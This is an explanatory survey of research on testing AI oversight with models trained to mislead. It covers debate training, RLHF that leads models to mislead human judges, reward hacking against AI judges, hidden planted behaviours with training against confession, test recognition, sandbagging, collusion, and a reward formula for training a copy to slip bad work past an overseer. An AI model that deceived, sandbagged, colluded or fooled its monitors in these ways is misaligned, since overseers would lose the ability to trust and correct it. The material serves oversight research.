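Reward training gives a model practice at misleading a judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to persuade a judge about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they first fine-tuned on people's verdicts because before that it agreed with a consultant 72% of the time. The small model wrote alternative speeches for the same side, and training moved it towards the ones that left the judge more confident in that side. They trained one version as a debater and another as a consultant, which had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and they rewarded neither for being right.

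Debate training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67% and raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points on a test of 433 questions. Little of debate's advantage over consultancy seems to have come from rebuttal. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, 75% after reading two consultants who never saw each other's speeches, and 68% after reading one consultant.

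The consultant also became more persuasive, winning the judge over in about 50% of cases instead of 36%, but the judge's accuracy showed no trend. Stable accuracy can hide a change that matters for oversight. Suppose accuracy was 68% both before and after training. With right and wrong sides assigned equally often, the judge would have accepted 54% of correct answers and 18% of wrong ones before training, and 68% and 32% after. The share of wrong answers accepted would have nearly doubled, but accuracy would have stayed the same because the judge also accepted more correct answers.

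After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had at the start. The consultant quoted less, though this trend was barely significant, and took 98% of the quoted material in its second speech from its first. What the debaters learned also worked on GPT-4o, a judge that was not used in training. Its verdicts on the different versions of the debater correlated at 0.98 with the original judge's, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The consultant seems to have learned some things that persuaded only the judge it trained against, so a model that fools one overseer may be a poor test of another.

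Arnesen and colleagues assigned the wrong answers themselves, whereas Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for misleading behavior that nobody had asked for. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems, using automatic rewards meant to imitate human approval. They paid 35 experienced readers and 10 computing and engineering students to judge answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program. Correctness barely improved, but people approved of the answers more often. The last two columns below give the percentage of wrong answers that people accepted on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

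| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Passages, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

On the programming task, the judges made more mistakes on the trained model's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests. The trained passage model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Wen and colleagues distinguish this unintended misleading from the intended kind that researchers plant. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on planted misbehaviour did little better than guessing on their models, so they conclude that planted cases are a poor benchmark for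 unintended ones.

Whether this misleading was unintended is now in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll on the site of ICLR, which had published the paper, examines the paper's code. On the passage task, the reward model never saw the story. The model in training saw a story cut so short that in roughly 86 to 88% of cases the remaining text didn't settle the question. It therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could learn only to sound correct. In their rerun of the original set-up, the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

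Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original. The evidence against the original result is also incomplete, because they reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. When they put the missing-text faults back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so something besides the missing text contributed to that pattern. On the programming task, they found that the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't retrain the models. When contacted, Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as part of the design, saying that real human judges also work with incomplete information.

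The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it is still useful for building model organisms. People who could read the passage accepted more of the model's wrong answers after training. This happened because the training offered little extra reward for correct answers, a condition that experimenters can create deliberately.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval can go wrong outside the laboratory. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o so sycophantic that it praised a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. However, *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), which studies models that answer harmful requests with deliberately faulty information, compared six public models before and after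 preference training and found no consistent increase in such faking, though a sample of six could reveal only a large difference.

The clearest later demonstration uses reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model replaces the human judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during the experiment. It voted eight times on each solution, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement. As training went on, the reward rose, accuracy fell, and the judge got worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers hadn't told the model to mislead or shown it misleading examples.

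Adding a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong kept the judge's performance stable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The critic could also mislead the judge. In early runs with no word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but made the critiques somewhat less clear. Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment on mathematics, by Wells and colleagues, in which training against a weaker judge raised accuracy but also led the debaters to exploit the judge.

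Kenton and colleagues also started some runs with a model instructed to behave badly. Accuracy rose anyway, because the reward outweighed the instructions. Experimenters therefore can't rely on a prompt to keep a model adversarial during training.

Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably produce an adversary either. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, reports that getting models to cheat this way was harder than expected. In separate fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized cheating from one coding problem to others much more readily than Qwen 3 models did, so results from one family of models may not apply to another.

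### Planting a habit with examples

Training on examples gives researchers the most control over what the model does. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of such model organisms so far, with 56 models built on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety.

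Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to show each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe a model behaving that way. At first many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which a competent deceiver wouldn't do, so the researchers trained them further not to confess, in a milder and a stronger form. Combining the fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two forms of further training produced 56 models.

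The overseer was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned a target model and then submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run succeeded if another model judged any of the guesses correct. The agent made 16 attempts on each target model with each set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target model then continued as plain text.

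These averages combine very different results from different organisms. On models trained on documents, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. On models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse. Averaged over all tools, success was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. If Sheshadri and colleagues had built only the easiest type, they would have reported that their best tool finds most hidden behaviours.

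This may be partly because they tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models, all of which had received the milder training against confession. They also warn that narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that emerged gradually during ordinary training. Even in the hardest of the 56 models, the behaviour may therefore be easier to find than in a real case.

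### Whether a role-playing model deceives anyone

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether any of these models deceive in the sense that matters, which is strategic deception. They define this as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, and compare it with deception in animals. A stick insect's shape misleads predators, and an opossum plays dead by reflex. A bluffing poker player acts on a belief about what the opponent will think, and would play differently if that belief changed. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever a certain phrase appears may be closer to the opossum.

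Another doubt about instructed models is that they may be playing a role, as an actor does on stage, rather than trying to fool anyone. One honesty test casts the model as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues told the model that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself, it almost always dropped the persona.

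A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true, in which case it isn't lying. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and it kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning. They think it had more or less adopted the belief. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

They had hoped fine-tuning would solve these problems but concluded that it doesn't. Training on examples shapes what a model does, but the researcher still has to find out what it believes. Training it not to confess makes this harder, since the researcher can no longer rely on its answers. They suggest planting beliefs that affect the model's actions as well as its statements. Many of the behaviours in *AuditBench* have this property. For example, a model that favours one country does so in its advice whether or not it admits it.

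Someone testing an overseer can reply that the model's intent doesn't matter to them, because the overseer sees only the output. If a role-playing model and a scheming one write the same false argument, the overseer will react to it in the same way, so the experiment needs only convincing wrong outputs, whatever caused them. Smith and colleagues are concerned with detectors of deceptive intent, which need examples with the right intent, but a person judging whether a proof is correct doesn't need such examples.

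The reply holds when the overseer judges each output on its content and the test outputs are as convincing as those the real system would produce. Experimenters can check only part of the second condition. They can measure how often each organism's wrong answers get past the overseer and use the organism that succeeds most often. They can't know how much better a superhuman system would be at this, so the result is an optimistic estimate of how well the overseer would do against that system.

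Testing oversight on a model built to mislead fails when any part of the oversight procedure depends on why the model lies. For example, if the overseer can question the model, a request to stop role-playing might expose every model that was instructed to lie but have no effect on a system with its own reasons to lie. The same problem applies to methods that read the model's internal activations and to attempts to train the deception away.

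The reply is also incomplete if the real system can choose when to lie. Suppose an overseer rejects 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. In an experiment where half the answers are wrong, about 88% of the rejections are justified. If the real system lies once in a thousand answers and is otherwise right, fewer than 1% of the rejections are justified, and people may soon start ignoring them. Instructed models lie as often as the experimenter tells them to, so the experimenter has to choose a realistic rate.

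### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It can lead a model to hide bad behaviour. It could also distort results in the other direction by making a model lie to fit the story, as the secret-agent scenario suggests.

Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to meet a given prompt in real use, and compared scenarios from the honesty test with prompts that real developers had written. Every model except Gemma found most groups of test scenarios much less plausible than the real prompts, and larger, newer models were generally the most sceptical. Because the question itself could have made the models suspicious, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, more neutrally, to guess the job of each prompt's writer. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer for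 the test scenarios, but rarely for the real prompts.

This shows that a model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it considers the possibility unprompted, though the stage directions in the secret agent's reply suggest that it sometimes does. All four models tested found the plain statement that Gemini was Qwen far more plausible than the elaborate scenarios, so models may be less likely to recognise simpler set-ups as tests.

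*AuditBench* adds evidence from 2026 that a model can be trained to act on such recognition. One of its planted behaviours appears only when the model believes it is generating synthetic training data, and another only when the user is an Anthropic researcher. The auditing agent rarely found the second behaviour through ordinary chat, because it first had to think of posing as such a researcher. A tool that has the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models trained less heavily against confessing. These experiments don't measure how often a model without such training changes its behaviour when it notices a test.

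### How much closer an organism brings the experiment

A misleading model organism directly reduces one of the seven differences, because the system in the experiment misleads. Reward training reduces it most, because the model finds its own ways to get past the overseer. Some difference remains because the researchers decided what the model would gain by misleading, while a system with its own aims could decide that for itself.

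Model organisms depend even more than other designs on the experimenter knowing which answers are wrong or which behaviour was planted, and that record can be incomplete. Llama 3.3 already had quirks before Sheshadri and colleagues trained it, so their agent could report a real problem and still be marked wrong. Shared errors are also possible, because language models both measured the planted behaviours and marked the agent's guesses.

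Building a model that misleads on purpose doesn't make the capability gap between model and judge more like the gap between a superhuman system and its overseers, in either size or kind. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, the judge was a much larger model than the debaters, whose only advantage was having read the story. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and the model it judged solved about three quarters at its best.

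Building model organisms in several ways slightly reduces the problem of testing on familiar tasks, because a procedure tuned on one type is then tested on others. The model may still recognise the test, and elaborate instructions probably make this more likely. Fine-tuned and reward-trained organisms at least let the experimenter use realistic prompts, because a planted habit doesn't need a fictional scenario to trigger it.

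## Testing an oversight procedure against a model trained to mislead it

A model organism's success at fooling one overseer is weak evidence that it could fool another. Arnesen and colleagues found that their consultants' tricks carried over poorly to a new judge. In 2023 Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a more specific test, in which a developer trains a copy of a model to get bad work past an oversight procedure before using the model under that procedure. If the copy fails, the developer has evidence about the model it is about to use and doesn't have to extrapolate from weaker ones.

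Shlegeris and Greenblatt call the property under test local adequacy. An oversight procedure is locally adequate if it can recognise the harmful actions of one particular model in one particular setting, at least where the model knows that the action is harmful. A procedure may be adequate when a model writes code but inadequate when the same model gives advice, so the developer has to repeat the test for each use. They call the test meta-level adversarial evaluation because it looks for models that make an oversight procedure fail, whereas most adversarial testing looks for inputs that make a model misbehave.

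Suppose a developer uses a model to write code for the datacentre that runs its most powerful systems. The model might insert a security hole that no reviewer notices, and the developer would have no way to count the holes its reviewers missed.

1. The developer checks that the model can't sabotage the experiment, for instance by holding back during training.
2. The developer chooses a proxy failure. This is a bad action that the experimenter can verify, and that is about as hard to get past the overseer as the failure nobody could verify.
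3. A red team (people whose job is to make the procedure fail) fine-tunes a copy of the model to do as badly as possible according to the experimenter's hidden information, while scoring about as well with the overseer as a normally trained copy does. The researchers suggest requiring that the bad copy's average score be above the tenth percentile of normal scores, and that no single action score much worse than anything normal training produces.
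4. The developer repeats this with other proxy failures and judges from all the results how likely the procedure is to catch the real one. If the red team succeeds, the developer changes the procedure and tests it again.

A simple way to train the bad copy is to combine two scores into one reward:

reward = α × (overseer's score) − (1 − α) × (true score)

The true score comes from the hidden information, and α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the model trains only on the overseer's score, as in an ordinary sandwiching experiment. Lower values reward it for low true scores. The example below uses invented scores for three answers.

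| Answer | Overseer's score | True score | Reward at α = 1 | Reward at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Bad, and obviously so | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Bad but convincing | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

At α = 0.8, training favours a convincing bad answer over a good one, but still favours the good answer if the model can't produce a convincing bad one. The red team repeats the training at several values of α and plots the true score against the overseer's. A procedure is weak if the true score can fall a long way while the overseer's hardly changes. Values of α below 0.5 are less useful. With a perfect overseer, the reward is (2α − 1) times the true score, so at those values the model would get a higher reward for plainly bad work that the overseer rejects than for good work.

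### Four ways to get a proxy failure

The simplest way to find proxy failures is to check some answers more thoroughly than the developer can in normal use. If reviewers usually have five minutes per answer, the experimenter can give them five hours per answer on a sample, and any answer that passes the short review but fails the long one is a proxy failure. Developers already do something like this when they compare quick training labels with careful ones.

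A developer can also change the setting so that the bad action leaves an obvious trace. In the datacentre, the red team could train the model to write code that passes review and then deletes a certain file on a server it has no permission to use. Deleting the file and doing subtle damage both require access to the server, which is the hard part. Deleting the file is a valid proxy for the real attack only if the oversight procedure would stop both or neither.

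If the developer can't arrange a visible trace, it can use a setting where someone knows more than the overseers. Suppose mathematicians want a model's help in a new field and fear that they couldn't recognise deliberately bad advice. The experimenter could run the test in number theory, with overseers who know as little about it as the real overseers do about the new field. Number theorists supply the true score, and the red team trains the model to give advice that looks good to these overseers but bad to the number theorists. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expect this to work often, because people have put enormous effort into specialities that others know almost nothing about. Backtesting, in which overseers judge forecasts of events that have already happened, works on the same principle.

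The last method needs no answer key. The red team trains two copies of the model to give contradictory answers to the same questions while both satisfy the overseer. At least one of the two answers must be wrong, so the overseer has accepted a bad answer, even if nobody knows which. But if the red team fails to produce such a pair, the overseer may still be pushing every model towards the same wrong answer. The researchers therefore recommend combining this method with tests that do have an answer key.

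They expect this to work better for catching outrageous actions than for noticing that an answer is less helpful than it could have been, because outrageous actions are easier to measure.

### Conditions for trusting the result

Shlegeris and Greenblatt claim that the procedure is locally adequate if the red team can't train the model to commit the proxy failures unnoticed. For this to hold, the proxy failures have to resemble the real ones in difficulty, and the red team has to be able to bring out the model's full ability.

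How closely a model trained to mislead resembles one that is actually deceptive depends on how well people understand the ways a model might deceive them. The researchers think that inventing a deceptive strategy is much easier than carrying it out, so people might be able to anticipate the strategies of models somewhat smarter than themselves. The researchers expect that people will eventually be unable to do this.

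The red team might fail to bring out the model's full ability if the model is already misaligned. Such a model could avoid exploiting a weakness during the test in order to use it later, which researchers call sandbagging. Training normally prevents this by strengthening any successful behaviour the model shows even occasionally, but it can't strengthen behaviour that never appears. Shlegeris and Greenblatt give the example of a secret phrase that copies of a model would use to signal one another to rebel. If the model never says the phrase during training, it can't be rewarded for saying it. They think training will overcome sandbagging in most important settings, except those where rewards are extremely rare. Sometimes the developer only needs to estimate what the model could do if it tried, which is easier because trends across smaller models can inform the estimate.

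A commenter asked about a model that manipulates its own training (gradient hacking) and also manipulates any test for that ability. The reply was that developers should test for simpler skills that gradient hacking requires, such as predicting how training on a certain example would change the model's own internals. They should run these tests on smaller models and throughout training. A model should acquire these skills before it can manipulate its training, so the tests should give a warning. This is plausible, but the order in which the abilities appear is a guess.

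The proposal is less settled for procedures in which AI assistants help the overseer, which include most of those researchers now study. The assistants might collude with the model they are checking, so the red team has to test the whole system at once. It does this by finding a set of models that all get about as much reward as they normally would while the overseer misses a proxy failure. The researchers tried to define this formally. One attempt used the idea of an equilibrium from game theory, a state in which no model could gain by changing its behaviour alone. But if the red team freezes every model except one and keeps training that one, it will probably learn to exploit the others, which would mean the system was not at an equilibrium. It is also unclear what an equilibrium means for copies that share the same weights. Every formal version they devised had a counterexample, though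 they found the counterexamples unrealistic and had spent only a couple of person-days on the problem. They suggested using common sense to decide whether a red team had shown a real failure. That may be enough for a research team, but it is a weak basis for a safety claim that outsiders have to check.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt also recommend sandwiching. A change to training that makes a model more honest without making the overseer any stronger would show up in a sandwiching experiment but not in theirs. However, a misaligned model could behave well in the sandwiching experiment to make the procedure look better than it is.

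### The CodeNames experiment

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the idea to a simplified version of the party game CodeNames. The board has six good words and four bad ones. One player gives a clue, and the other guesses the words closest to the clue until it picks a bad one. The score is the number of good words guessed. The guesser was a fixed program that measures similarity between words. The clue-giver was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which the researchers trained by reinforcement learning to please an overseer.

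The overseers were short programs that could ask the guesser which of two words was closer to a clue. One had no flaws, and the researchers gave each of the others a flaw that people also have.

- The lazy overseer skips two of the six good words, so it sometimes underrates a clue.
- The negligent overseer skips two of the four bad words, so it sometimes overrates a clue.
- The biased overseer halves the similarity of two bad words to the clue, which has nearly the same effect as skipping them.

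The researchers compared three oversight procedures. In plain scoring, the overseer estimates the score by itself. In the second, the model lists the words it is aiming for and the overseer decides whether the guesser would pick them all. The researchers call this consultancy, although the model only defends its own clue. It makes laziness harmless because the overseer no longer has to go through the good words. In the third, a second model criticises the clue by naming a bad word that the guesser would pick before one of the targets, and the overseer only decides whether any criticism is valid. This makes negligence harmless too. Neither consultancy nor criticism corrects bias, since the overseer still makes the final comparison.

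To make the clue-giver adversarial, the researchers changed its reward so that it gained when the flawed overseer rated its clue higher than a flawless one would. The reward stayed the same when the two overseers agreed. An earlier version of the reward, which lacked this property, had made the trained model worse even under a flawless overseer.

The table shows the average true score over 4,096 games, without the adversarial incentive and with it at a strength of 0.75. The last column shows how the incentive affected the flawed overseer's own score.

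| Procedure | Overseer's flaw | True score, no incentive | True score, with incentive | Change in overseer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scoring | None | 3.29 | 3.29 | 0 |
| Plain scoring | Lazy | 3.06 | 2.71 | −0.10 |
| Plain scoring | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 | −0.22 |
| Plain scoring | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 | −0.32 |
| Consultancy | None or lazy | 3.11 | 3.11 | 0 |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 | −0.06 |
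| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 | 2.38 | −0.02 |
| Critiques | None, lazy or negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 | +0.02 |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 | +0.22 |

With plain scoring and a negligent overseer, the clues' true score fell by more than a third, and the overseer noticed almost none of the drop. Even with a milder flaw, where the overseer skipped only one bad word, the true score under plain scoring fell by about 0.65 at a strength of 0.375, while the overseer's score fell by only 0.05. Under consultancy, the milder flaw had no visible effect. An ordinary sandwiching experiment, with no incentive to deceive, would have revealed little of the weakness in plain scoring.

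The good results for critiques give little evidence about how well critiques would work in other tasks. The researchers point out that the code determines in advance whether a procedure fully corrects a flaw or doesn't affect it at all. The experiment therefore shows that the test can tell a sound procedure from an unsound one when the difference is known. A commenter added that the game protects the overseer from misleading criticism, because the strongest possible criticism names the bad word closest to the clue, and that word does decide the score. In a real debate, a critic can raise a persuasive objection to a correct answer.

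To extend such results to a real task, the researchers recommend identifying which of the overseer's weaknesses the procedure compensates for, then arguing that the same mechanism would work in that task. Their example is judging a draft law. An AI assistant could read the whole text and predict its effects, so an overseer who skims would do less harm. The overseer would still have to decide whether those effects are what the law was meant to achieve, and a biased overseer would get that wrong even with help.

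### Reading a null result

When a red team fails, how much the null result means depends on how many times the team tried and how good it was. Suppose a trained adversary makes 300 independent attempts to get a proxy failure past the overseer and never succeeds. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the experimenter can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. By the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the success rate when no attempt succeeds is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

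A success rate just under 1% would still let nearly 100 bad actions through in 10,000 attempts. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without a success. The attempts also have to be independent samples of whatever the experimenter wants to generalise about. Three hundred answers from one trained copy limit the estimated success rate for that copy only. If the question is whether another training run would find a way past the procedure, the sample size is the number of runs, and ten failed runs are compatible with a success rate as high as 26% for the next.

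This arithmetic doesn't apply to a better adversary. In the CodeNames experiment, the researchers also replaced the language model with a simple search program that drew eight possible clues and chose the best under the same reward. Under consultancy with a negligent overseer, the incentive lowered the language model's true score from 2.70 to 2.35 and the search program's from 2.16 to 1.09. An experimenter who had tried only the language model would have thought the procedure much safer than it was. The researchers aren't sure why the search program was so much better at this, but they suspect it exploited random quirks in how the guesser measures similarity. The language models were also still improving when training stopped.

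The same thing happens with current models and experts' grades as the answer key. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge attempts to replicate published research against long lists of requirements. The adversary changed only how the work was presented, choosing the version the judge liked best. On one attempt, a judge that assessed all the requirements at once wrongly accepted 8% of the unmet ones when the adversary had one version to offer, and 30% when it had eight to choose from. Dividing the requirements among several separate judges kept the figure at 4%. That was the largest effect among the four attempts they examined, and the average reduction was 9 percentage points. A procedure that passes a test against one kind of adversary may still fail against another. Dividing the work didn't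 stop adversaries that argued persuasively about each requirement separately, and Akinwande and colleagues had to add debate-style opposition to resist those.

### Planting a flaw to test the adversary

A red team's failure to mislead the overseer can mean that the procedure is sound or that the red team is weak. Experimenters distinguish such explanations with a positive control, which tests whether their method detects an effect they know is present. For oversight, the experimenter plants a flaw in the overseer and has the red team train an adversary in the usual way, without telling the team about the flaw. If the adversary doesn't find the flaw, the red team's failure against the real overseer is very little evidence that the procedure is sound.

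Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers have more experience with this problem. An adversarial example is an image with changes that are too small for a person to notice but make a classifier give the wrong answer. Many researchers have published defences that withstood the attack they tested, only for a stronger attack to succeed later.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a positive control for tests of adversarial robustness. The researchers replace the last layer of the defended classifier with one that sorts images into two classes. The new layer puts images very close to the original in one class and some images at the limit of the permitted change in the other, so an adversarial example certainly exists within the limit. They then run the attack from the original study, which should find one almost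 every time.

In eleven of thirteen published studies, the attack found the planted example in fewer than 95% of cases and so failed the control. Other attacks eventually broke all thirteen defences. In one study, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this to a mistake in the code, corrected it and ran the attack for longer. The attack then found the planted example every time, and the real defended classifier's accuracy under attack fell from about 60% to 1% or less.

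The two studies that passed the control despite being flawed show its limits. In one, the attack itself worked, but the researchers had aimed it at the classifier's own prediction instead of the correct label. The classifier with the planted flaw makes no mistakes before the attack, so its prediction always matched the correct label and the control couldn't reveal the error. In the other, the planted flaw was so easy to find that random guessing found it more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every attack with random search. A planted flaw can also be too hard to find. Four of the improved attacks broke the real defence but failed the control, so failing it doesn't prove that an attack is useless.

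In the CodeNames experiment, the biased overseer works as a positive control for critiques, because they don't correct its flaw. The incentive lowered the language model's true score by only 0.20 against that overseer, so the language model was poor at finding flaws under this procedure, and its near-zero change against the other overseers is weak evidence that critiques corrected their flaws. The search program lost 1.09 points against the biased overseer and nothing against the others, which is much stronger evidence.

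A positive control can't rule out deliberate sandbagging, because a misaligned model that recognised the planted flaw as part of a test could exploit it and not reveal the real ones.

### Whether the test escapes analogy

One commenter on the 2023 proposal liked it, but thought it would work only if AI progress involved no jump so large that weak and strong systems had nothing in common. The proposers replied that they didn't rely on comparing weak and strong systems, because the developer runs the test on the model it intends to use. The commenter answered that the method still depended on an analogy, since it catches dangerous models that defeat oversight for the same underlying reasons as less dangerous ones. When pressed, the commenter conceded a slight misunderstanding but still saw the test as evidence about untested situations. The proposers didn't want to use it that way, and said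 they would run it in every situation in which they deployed the model.

The proposers are right that their test involves no extrapolation from weaker models, but it still relies on an analogy between the proxy failure and the failure that nobody can verify. The analogy is close when the model has to break into the same server in both cases, and looser when misleading newcomers to number theory stands in for misleading mathematicians in a new field. Suitable proxies also get harder to find as models improve. Once a model surpasses every number theorist, number theorists can no longer supply the true score, and the developer has to rely on bad actions that leave a visible trace and on contradictions between copies of the model.

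### How much of the distance it closes

Running the test on the model that the developer is about to deploy removes two of the seven differences, the small size of the capability gap and the possibility of closing it by teaching. The overseer faces exactly the gap it will face in use. The experiments do not yet have this advantage. In CodeNames, a 7-billion-parameter model faced a short program with known flaws. Shlegeris later regretted that there was still little empirical work on the idea.

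The test also covers a model that is trying to mislead, to the extent that training can bring out that ability. A model with its own aims might still find methods that the red team's training didn't uncover.

The developer needs an answer key for most proxy failures, but not for the real task. For the two contradicting copies, the developer needs only someone who can recognise a contradiction. A deleted file also serves as an answer key that shares no errors with the overseer. An answer key made by having the same reviewers check for longer does share the overseer's errors, because people who hold a false belief will probably still hold it after five hours.

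Shlegeris and Greenblatt do not try to hide the test from the model. The model's ability to recognise the test matters only if it can sandbag (deliberately underperform) despite being trained to do its best, but in that case it matters a great deal. This difference between the test and deployment is therefore as serious as the doubt about whether training prevents sandbagging.

Testing a procedure in the setting where it will be used removes much of the difference between practised and unfamiliar tasks. But the developer can reintroduce that difference by repairing the procedure after each defeat and retesting it on the same proxy failures. After enough rounds, the procedure will stop those failures whether or not it stops any others.

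## Testing on task families fixed in advance

An oversight procedure that researchers tune and test on the same dataset will usually score higher there than on other data, a problem called overfitting.

Part of the excess is luck. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of the debate instructions, and the overseer's true accuracy is 70% with each. On a test of 200 questions, chance moves each score by about 3 points in either direction. If the 20 scores vary independently, the best will be around 76%, and the team will report a 6-point gain that doesn't exist.

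Another part of the improvement is real but limited to similar tasks. A team that works on questions about stories may find that overseers do better when they search the text for every quotation. This will help with new stories, but not with checking a mathematical proof.

Researchers have three remedies, which deal with different parts of the problem.

- Held-out questions come from the dataset the team is working on, but the team sets them aside until the end. They remove the luck, because the winning version has no special advantage on fresh questions. They can't show whether the procedure works on another kind of task.
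- A held-out task family is a whole kind of task that the team leaves unused while it develops the procedure and uses only to test it. It can reveal that a real gain was narrow.
- Preregistration means publishing the procedure, tasks, predictions and analysis before collecting the data. It prevents researchers from making convenient choices once they have seen the results, such as dropping a family on which the procedure failed.

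Held-out task families matter for oversight research because a procedure's benefit can depend heavily on the task. For example, Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped most overseers who couldn't see the source article but had mixed effects when everyone saw the same material.

### Steps of a preregistered test

1. The team freezes the procedure. It fixes the models, the instructions, the interface and the rule that turns an overseer's confidence into a verdict.
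2. It names the families, which should differ from the development tasks in ways that might matter, such as the subject or what the overseer lacks. Ideally someone outside the team chooses them, since a team may favour families on which it expects to do well.
3. It predicts the effect in each family compared with a stated baseline, and says which result would count as a failure.
4. It registers the plan with a public registry, which records the date.
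5. It runs the test once.
6. It reports everything, including the families that went badly and any departure from the plan.

The hardest part of this design is running the test only once. If the team repairs the procedure after seeing a failure, the families it used become development tasks, and it needs new ones for the next test. Families with a good answer key are scarce, so a team can run only a few rounds.

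### What six families can show

Suppose a team tests its frozen procedure on six held-out families and measures how many points it adds to the overseer's accuracy in each. The mean gain is 8 points, with a standard deviation of 10 points across families.

The 95% confidence interval gives the plausible range for the mean gain over all families of this sort:

8 ± 2.57 × 10 / √6 = 8 ± 10.5, or about −2.5 to 18.5

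The factor 2.57 comes from Student's t-distribution. It would be 1.96 if the team knew the spread exactly, but six results give only a rough estimate.

The 95% prediction interval gives the plausible range for the gain in one new family:

8 ± 2.57 × 10 × √(1 + 1/6) = 8 ± 27.8, or about −20 to 36

The 1 under the square root accounts for how far a single family can lie from the mean, and the 1/6 accounts for the team's uncertainty about the mean.

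A developer who wants to use the procedure on a kind of work that nobody can score needs the prediction interval, because that work is one new family, and the procedure could lower accuracy there while raising it on average. Even if the true mean gain were exactly 8 points and the true spread exactly 10, the procedure would lower accuracy in about one new family in five.

Asking more questions in each family hardly narrows the prediction interval. More questions reduce the noise in each family's measured gain, but not the real differences between families. Suppose the real spread between families is 10 points and accuracy is around 70%. With 400 questions per family, each answered by one overseer with the procedure and another without it, noise raises the observed spread to about 10.5 points. With 4,000 questions, the observed spread would be about 10.05 points, and the interval would shrink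 from 29 points on either side of the mean to 28.

Adding families helps more, up to a limit. If 20 families gave the same mean and spread, the confidence interval would run from about 3 to 13, so the team could be fairly sure that the procedure helps on average. The prediction interval would still run from −13 to 29. Even with unlimited families, it would only narrow to between −12 and 28.

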